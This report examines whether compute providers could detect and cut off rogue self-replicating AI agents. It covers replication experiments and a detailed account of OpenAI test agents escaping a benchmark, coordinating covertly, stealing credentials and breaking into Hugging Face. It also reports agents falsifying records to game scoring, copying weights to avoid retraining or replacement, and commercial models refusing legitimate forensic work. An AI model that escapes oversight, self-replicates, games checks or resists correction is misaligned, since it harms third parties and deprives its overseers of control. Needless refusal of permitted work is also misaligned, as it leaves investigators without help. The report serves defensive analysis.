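One installation can serve several agents at once, which may lower the cost per agent, but a rogue agent that used a large model would still have to pay thousands of dollars a month or take over someone else's chips. Botnet operators didn't have this expense because the owners of the infected computers paid for the hardware and electricity. At MaxiDed, a dedicated server on which abuse was allowed typically cost $146 a month.

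### What would an agent lose by moving to a smaller model?

An agent that moved from the best closed model to the best open-weight one would lose a few months of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. Moonshot AI reported that its K3 model scored 88.3 percent on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model. K3 trailed on a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 43.5 percent without tools against 53.3 for Fable 5.

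The loss from moving to a home computer is harder to estimate. Willison reported that in August 2026 Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on an index that combines several tests, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. In July, Fable 5 led with 60 and K3 scored 57 on nearly the same scale, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that compiles the index. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming card, therefore trailed the leader by only about eight points.

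The gap looks wider on the harder tasks that Artificial Analysis introduced in September, when every score fell. Fable 5 dropped to 50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 36, which doubled the gap between them from 7 points to 14. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had tied with Qwen3.8 27B in August, dropped to 38, and Qwen3.8 27B would probably have fallen about as far. The newest closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 53.

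By late November the index had changed again, and Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 on the new scale, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. It earned that score at its most thorough setting, taking almost 29 minutes per task. With step-by-step reasoning off, it took about 13 minutes and scored 10. An agent running on this model would therefore be slow as well as less capable, and slower still on a home computer.

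Large open-weight models also do badly on some kinds of work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 60 programming tasks that require an agent to choose a design and spot hidden risks, as a senior engineer would. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 percent, while the closed Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 percent. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon, also closed, scored 16.1 percent, so the scores depend as much on the particular model as on whether its weights are open.

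In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the lag might be longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. By that estimate, an agent forced onto a home computer in late 2026 would be about as capable as, or somewhat less capable than, the best agents of late 2025 or early 2026. Some of those agents could already copy a model to another machine.

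### Could an agent make the copies itself?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Earlier versions of the idea included METR's own "autonomous replication and adaptation" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation". Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that all of them treated self-replication as a core ability.

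In 2024, AI systems that could copy themselves reliably seemed some way off, and many people still thought so a year later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR's analysis, warned that shutting down servers would no longer work against such a system, but judged that models were well short of this ability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, while replication was thought to require completing tasks that last weeks.

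Air and colleagues cite a later METR finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 37 hours, nearly a working week, by December 2026. One or two more doublings would make it two to four working weeks. This is only an extrapolation, and agents were able to replicate in simple settings well before then.

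Researchers first tested the steps separately. RepliBench, a 2025 test set, covered obtaining resources, stealing weights, installing a model on new hardware and staying there. Allowed ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 task groups. In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. When Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to a second machine, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself there in 70 percent of attempts.

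Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a machine and then install a working copy there. None of the tests above required both. They placed an agent on one machine and told it to get into another, which had a deliberately simple security flaw, and start a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
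|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Qwen models often refused because the task involved unauthorised access, but these refusals offer little protection. A differently worded request could get around them, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

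In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. Each copy received the original instruction, so the last one could have continued if the researchers had not stopped it.

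The agents had an easier task in the experiments than they would elsewhere. They knew which machine to attack, and each target had one known type of flaw, no defences and suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines with such chips that an agent can reach and break into. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one other before someone stops it. With a one-in-three success rate, a copy would need to try more than three suitable machines on average, and few servers on the open internet have the chips.

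Some AI companies have come to give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and left it out of the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, where it no longer delays a model's release.

### Where could it run if the large clouds refused?

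Smaller compute providers are the obvious alternative. These firms rent out processors, including AI chips, and the specialists among them are often called "neoclouds". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves there. MindStudio's article on the warning argues that neoclouds have plenty of chips but weaker security than Amazon or Google. It also quotes the investor Sarah Guo, who observed that many AI start-ups have been moving into the business, whatever their original plans.

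This is a prediction about future agents, and the article doesn't measure how secure neoclouds are. But chips are clearly available outside the largest clouds. Air and colleagues rented their four machines from three smaller firms, HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. If the largest clouds refused an agent, it would therefore pay more and have fewer providers to choose from, but it could still rent machines elsewhere.

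Bulletproof hosts would be less useful to a self-contained agent than they were to botnet operators, because most of them now sublet ordinary servers, few of which have the chips to run a large model. A bulletproof host could sublet machines with AI chips, but it would have to pay for them and find a supplier that did not object. A dependent agent could keep its harness with a bulletproof host cheaply, but the developer could still withdraw the model.

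The agent could hijack machines without paying for them, as botnets have always done. To run a large model, it would need to take over servers in a data centre, where the chips are valuable and their owners have good reason to watch them. A small model could run on home computers with powerful gaming cards. There are many more of these, but their owners switch them off. A large model split among many home computers would run very slowly, because the machines would have to exchange data for every word it produced.

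An agent can also move to another country. The chain from Canada to India crossed three borders in under three hours, and a court in any of those countries would normally need far longer to issue an order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a population of agents has spread, nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. Nobody had that authority over botnets either, and their operators used servers abroad after the American disconnections of 2008.

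Refusal by every provider at once would mean shutting down much of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined this option, along with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools, as a response to an AI system that had already spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. One possibility was to interfere with the protocols that carry routes between autonomous systems. According to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, the internet has so many cables and so much spare capacity that this may be impossible in practice. Disconnecting McColo meant persuading its two main providers, but no small set of companies could close the whole internet by refusing service.

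How easily a refused agent could move to another provider would probably depend on the size of its model. MaxiDed's merchants had hundreds of suppliers of ordinary servers. An agent that needs seven or eighteen AI chips has fewer suppliers to choose from and must pay much more, while one that can manage with a 27-billion-parameter model has almost as many options as a botnet operator had.

### How hard would it be to shut down?

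Sceptics think an escaped agent would be easier to stop than these possibilities suggest. If it rented from a large cloud company, the company could end the contract at will, and would certainly end it if the agent stopped paying. To do more, the agent would need more chips, so it would have to deal with and pay more companies that might notice it. Banks and card networks can refuse to handle a customer's money, as they did with sellers of counterfeit software, even though the crime itself may be hard to prevent.

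A rogue agent may be a good customer, which weakens this argument. A cloud company acts quickly when a bill goes unpaid, but has much less reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints. The agent might also have a human partner who signs the contract. And many legitimate companies rent servers with eight AI chips, so providers could not refuse everyone who wants one.

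METR has published some evidence that supports the sceptics. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal model for its May 2026 report. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning unauthorised copies or tasks running inside the companies. But the agents lacked the means to make those deployments robust against people actively trying to shut them down, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings.

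That finding covers agents inside AI companies in early 2026. An AI company owns or rents all the machines involved and can switch them off without asking anyone. A rogue agent outside the company might run on machines belonging to dozens of companies and private people, most of whom would not know they were hosting it. Agents have also become more capable since then. But the finding still suggests that starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it going.

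### Why would a disconnected agent start again?

Botnets came back because their operators wanted them back. Rustock's operators moved their bots as soon as they could, while Srizbi's could have regained theirs but apparently decided it was not worth the effort.

There may be nobody who wants to restore an AI agent after a provider cuts it off. If a company's agent strays outside its permitted systems by mistake, the company will be glad to see it stopped. The agent may also have no aim beyond the task it was given. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the ability to self-replicate rose. A single refusal could be enough to stop an agent of this kind.

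Some agents, though, would have a human operator who wanted them to survive. Air and colleagues expect criminals and state-backed groups to have reasons to release self-replicating agents. Such an operator could rent new hardware and start again after every disconnection, as botnet operators did. The agents can also continue after the operator loses interest. Srizbi's bots went idle when they received no orders, but a self-contained agent that has instructions to spread passes those instructions on to each copy.

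An agent might also try to keep running because it treats the loss of service as an obstacle to its task. For example, an agent might have the job of keeping a company's website online. If a provider cancels one of the servers, the agent may set up a replacement elsewhere, as it would after a hardware failure. It could do this without any wish to survive if it needs a server to complete its task and has too little regard for why the old one disappeared.

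*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this situation, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly scales it down to reclaim computing resources. In an earlier version, the agent could keep the service available by scaling it back up in place. The new version makes the environment more hostile, so the agent may see copying itself elsewhere as a solution. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 work the paper cites, found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and faced similar operational pressure.

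The way developers train agents may encourage this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards a model for convincing people it has solved a problem, by whatever means it can find. METR reported that "agents routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent that cheats to finish a task might also take computing power it has no permission to use. An older theoretical argument is that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve for an agent that stays running and controls more resources, so training on long tasks may produce agents that resist being stopped.

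In experiments, AI models have copied their own weights or tried to, though mostly under special conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. Meinke and colleagues found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. These results show that a model can act to preserve itself, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

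Rustock's operators were people working elsewhere, so they could still make plans after McColo went offline. A dependent agent that loses its model can no longer plan, and its harness can only do what someone has already programmed it to do, such as try another account. A self-contained agent on a single server stops when the server does, so it can respond only if it has advance warning or another copy is already running. Atrivo's customers had weeks to move while its providers left one by one, and an agent with that much notice could also move.

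Agents with no motive to persist may also keep running after their tasks end, because nobody has switched them off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of copies that keep using resources and taking actions after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Unlike a botnet, these copies may have no operator and no reason to move. A provider that found one could permanently shut it down by ending the rental.

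## Could providers find a rogue AI agent and cut it off in time?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that distributes open-weight models. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to pass a test, and do not seem to have been trying to survive or spread. No one found out whose agents they were until twelve days after their first contact with the outside internet that month.

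### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must turn a flaw in a piece of software into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and most of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions, or at least clues to how the test was scored.

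OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and about 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The times below are in UTC and come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

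| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8th, 00:06 | The agents reach an outside website |
| 9th, 04:01 or 08:30 | They run commands on a server hosted by Modal, a cloud company |
| 10th, 09:41 | They find 14 working Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online |
| 11th, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives them internal data |
| 11th, 16:07 | They first run their own commands at Hugging Face |
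| 13th, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access |
| 16th | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17th | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19th, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its research network |
| 19th, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20th | The two companies compare evidence and link their investigations |
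| 21st | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The earlier time on 9 July comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's own account, and the later one comes from OpenAI. The earlier time is probably right, because OpenAI's records show the agents sharing instructions for entering the Modal server at 03:32, and Hugging Face had recovered logs from the server itself.

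### Who noticed?

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for related signals. The system found the pattern but did not mark the alert as critical, so nobody paged the on-call staff straight away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. noze says the signals were never connected, but Hugging Face's disclosure says they were. Much of the attack also took place over a weekend, as McColo's brief return had in 2008. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

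OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true only of what the agents did on OpenAI's own network. The alert on 19 July concerned internal accounts, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI was investigating.

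When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was asking as a possible victim. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by then, it could have asked OpenAI about it, and the companies might have identified the source three days earlier.

OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service, which failed. The staff who investigated found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

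Many researchers and companies each held part of the evidence against McColo. In 2026 a single company held most of the early evidence, but the leaders who handled the failure in July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

### Who cut off what?

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face closed the service they had entered through, cut off their internal access, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. About 57 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the last recorded action.

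The attack was already fading by then. noze gives Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions on each day:

| Date in July 2026 | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| 9th | 3,779 |
| 10th | 1,135 |
| 11th | 7,677 |
| 12th | 3,892 |
| 13th, until 14:14 | 1,130 |

Wijk and colleagues explain that many of the agents' test runs had ended by the morning of the 12th, including those of every agent they identified as a central coordinator. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scoring. Hugging Face's action still mattered, because the remaining agents copied some of its private source code early on the 13th. But an agent with no time limit might have kept up the pace of the 11th for much longer.

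The agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services, according to OpenAI. They relayed traffic through one, stored data on another and only read data from the other two. They also passed messages through public websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. noze reports that they used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one such service.

Unlike McColo's customers, who kept their control servers in one place, the 2026 agents spread their communications over ordinary services with many lawful users. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces parts of the company's report, describes how the agents changed channels when one was blocked and rebuilt their tools whenever a temporary server disappeared. Each service could have blocked the channel it hosted, but the agents would probably have found another.

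The relay was an application that one of Modal's customers had put online. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the application was shut down with its provider's cooperation but does not say when. ZenML is a secondary source, and neither company's report confirms this detail.

Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and it took several steps to do so:

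| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19th | Active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 |
| 20th | All new ExploitGym runs, and outside network access for its research containers |
| 23rd | The known workloads using the research model's family |
| 25th | All training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29th | One more version of the model, which was still running with little traffic |

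The last entry is worrying because OpenAI owned or controlled everything it needed to search, yet it found another running version ten days after it began shutting down the tests. A group of cloud companies looking for copies of an open-weight model would not even have a common list of machines to search.

### What can a compute provider see?

A compute provider knows the name on the account, how the customer pays, which machines the customer rents and how heavily they are used. It can also see how much data goes in and out, and usually where it goes. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use information they mostly had already to work out roughly how much computing a customer had used and whether the customer was training a large model or running one.

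None of this shows what a customer's program is for. Many companies run large models around the clock, and a rogue agent doing the same would look much like them. Providers could learn more by inspecting their customers' programs and data, but many customers would not accept this, and some encrypt their data.

The Modal server shows how little evidence of a rogue agent a provider may have. Modal says in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that its own platform was never breached. The customer had put an application online that would run code sent by anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The application was running another cybersecurity test, so it normally ran attack code from strangers.

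| What Modal could observe | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Identity | A real customer with no part in the attack |
| Payment | The same customer's account |
| Chip use | Ordinary computing, because the agents' model ran at OpenAI |
| Traffic | Connections to Hugging Face and many other public sites, some of them unusual |

Of these four, traffic gave Modal the best chance of noticing the agents. They were using a test application to forward requests and open tunnels to other networks, which a test application has little reason to do. But they compressed and disguised much of what they sent. A simple scan of Hugging Face's own logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that the company found after working out the agents' encoding. A provider that didn't know an attack had taken place would have found even less in the same traffic.

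A cloud company's traffic monitoring has caught an agent before. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from servers where Alibaba researchers were training an agent called ROME. The traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network and to mine cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of computing power. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but they compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the agent was responsible. It had diverted some of the processors meant for its training.

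The firewall caught ROME because cryptocurrency mining produces recognisable traffic that no training job needs. An agent that used its processors only to run a copy of itself would not produce such traffic. Even with ROME, the provider could see only that something was wrong, and the customer had to work out what. Hugging Face likewise had only partial information about an attacker in July 2026. It wrote on 16 July that it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, so it did not know which company to call.

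### Would identity checks help?

Banks must identify their customers, a practice known as "know your customer". In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The scheme would apply only above a certain amount, so that most customers would not notice it. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can suspend a rental at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold.

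Heim and colleagues went further the next year, proposing that providers act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, checking what customers said about their work and cutting off those who broke the rules. Providers would also have to protect the models on their machines from theft. Both proposals mainly addressed people training dangerous models rather than escaped agents.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, ensure their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on AI training. The identity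 checks rested on a separate order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

The reporting duty in the 2023 order would have done little to find a rogue agent, because its threshold applied to training a model, and an agent that has already obtained a model only needs to run it. The initial threshold was also high, at 10^26 operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training, so the seven chips needed to run a trillion-parameter model would take about 450 years to reach it.

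Identity checks could be more useful against an agent that rents its own machines. It would have to steal an identity or find a person willing to sign up for it, and either would give investigators a lead. The checks would have made no difference to the agents of July 2026, which never rented anything. They used leaked credentials and an application that someone else had left open. Modal's customer was genuine and would have passed even a perfect check.

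A provider can act against this without knowing who its customers are. Modal says it never opens its customers' servers to anonymous traffic by default and offers tools for requiring a login. A stricter provider could refuse to host an application that runs strangers' code unless the customer turns those tools on. That rule would make some lawful projects less convenient, but it would have deprived the agents of their relay.

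### Could providers act faster than in 2008?

In some respects they already have:

| | McColo, 2008 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent gathering evidence | Two years by researchers, four months by Krebs | Days |
| Who could end the activity | Two upstream providers together | OpenAI |
| From the decisive warning to the first cut-off | About a day | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| What the first cut-off missed | A spare connection, through which Rustock's operators recovered bots | Another version of the model, which ran until 29 July |

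The comparison makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it counts only from the alert on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping its tests three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and 22 days after the warning on 27 June.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine, and says its own AI tools did this in hours instead of the usual days. Telling providers what to look for is therefore no longer the slow step it was for Krebs and Spamhaus. The delays in 2026 came mostly from people who saw an alert and did not treat it as urgent.

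In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stops, though, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each copy in the chain took about 54 minutes. At that speed, an agent could make six successive copies in the time OpenAI took to respond, and 64 in the 57 hours of the attack on Hugging Face. Copying would be slower outside the laboratory, but a provider that stopped only the original would probably be too late if even one copy had succeeded.

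OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits. It wants its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff correctly traced the alarm to ExploitGym and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because the alarm was not false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds to an alarm.

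The monitoring system reads a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, since some of the agents wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised. But OpenAI is judging the system against an incident it has already studied, and future agents may write down less of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The agents did this to fool the automatic scoring and showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning.

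A compute provider could not use this method on most of its customers, because it does not see what their models write. It would have to rely on the developer to watch a closed model, and there might be nobody watching an open-weight one. OpenAI's hour is therefore close to the best case, in which the company running the agent also owns the machines, can read the agent's reasoning and wants to stop it.

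For the same reason, companies agreed easily in July 2026. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack, and it told Hugging Face the same day it learned the source. Someone who released an agent deliberately would try to get around a cut-off, as McColo did, and providers would have to persuade one another without the owner's help.

Providers would also need to keep the agent cut off. Telia briefly reconnected McColo, and OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests on 7 July before it understood what the agents had been doing. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Cutting off an agent is of limited use if later agents can use the keys and code it leaves behind.

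### What would a mistaken cut-off cost?

Automatic refusals hindered Hugging Face's own investigation during the attack. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the agents' commands, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. A smaller company without spare AI chips might not have been able to do this.

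Mistakes of this kind would be common if providers cut off customers automatically, because rogue agents are rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom ten are running a rogue agent. Its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. That makes about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones, so about 92 percent of the customers it flags are innocent. A better detector would reduce the number of false alarms, but the provider would still need a person to look at each case.

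The harm from an error depends on what the provider does while that person is looking. At the rents that Air and colleagues quoted, seven H100s cost between $17.50 and $28 an hour, so a 30-minute pause would waste $9 to $14 of computing time. A customer whose own users depend on the service could lose far more. Closing the account and erasing the data would do even more harm, as THE.Hosting's customers found when Dutch investigators seized its servers.

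Erasing the data would also destroy evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from logs it recovered from the Modal server. If someone had deleted that server when the first complaint arrived, the investigators would have lost much of their record of the agents' actions, including many of the failed attempts. A provider can avoid this by first blocking the server's outside connections and keeping a copy of its disk. The agent then can't use the server to do further harm elsewhere, and an innocent customer can get everything back.

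How much the provider cuts off also matters. Suspending the one application would have inconvenienced whoever was using it to run tests. If Hugging Face and other sites had refused all traffic from Modal, they would have cut off its other customers too, though Modal says the agents affected none of them. A provider that had traced the attack to OpenAI on Sunday 12 July could hardly have disconnected the whole company, which had many paying users and did not yet know that anything was wrong. The provider would have had to telephone someone there with the authority to stop a test that day.
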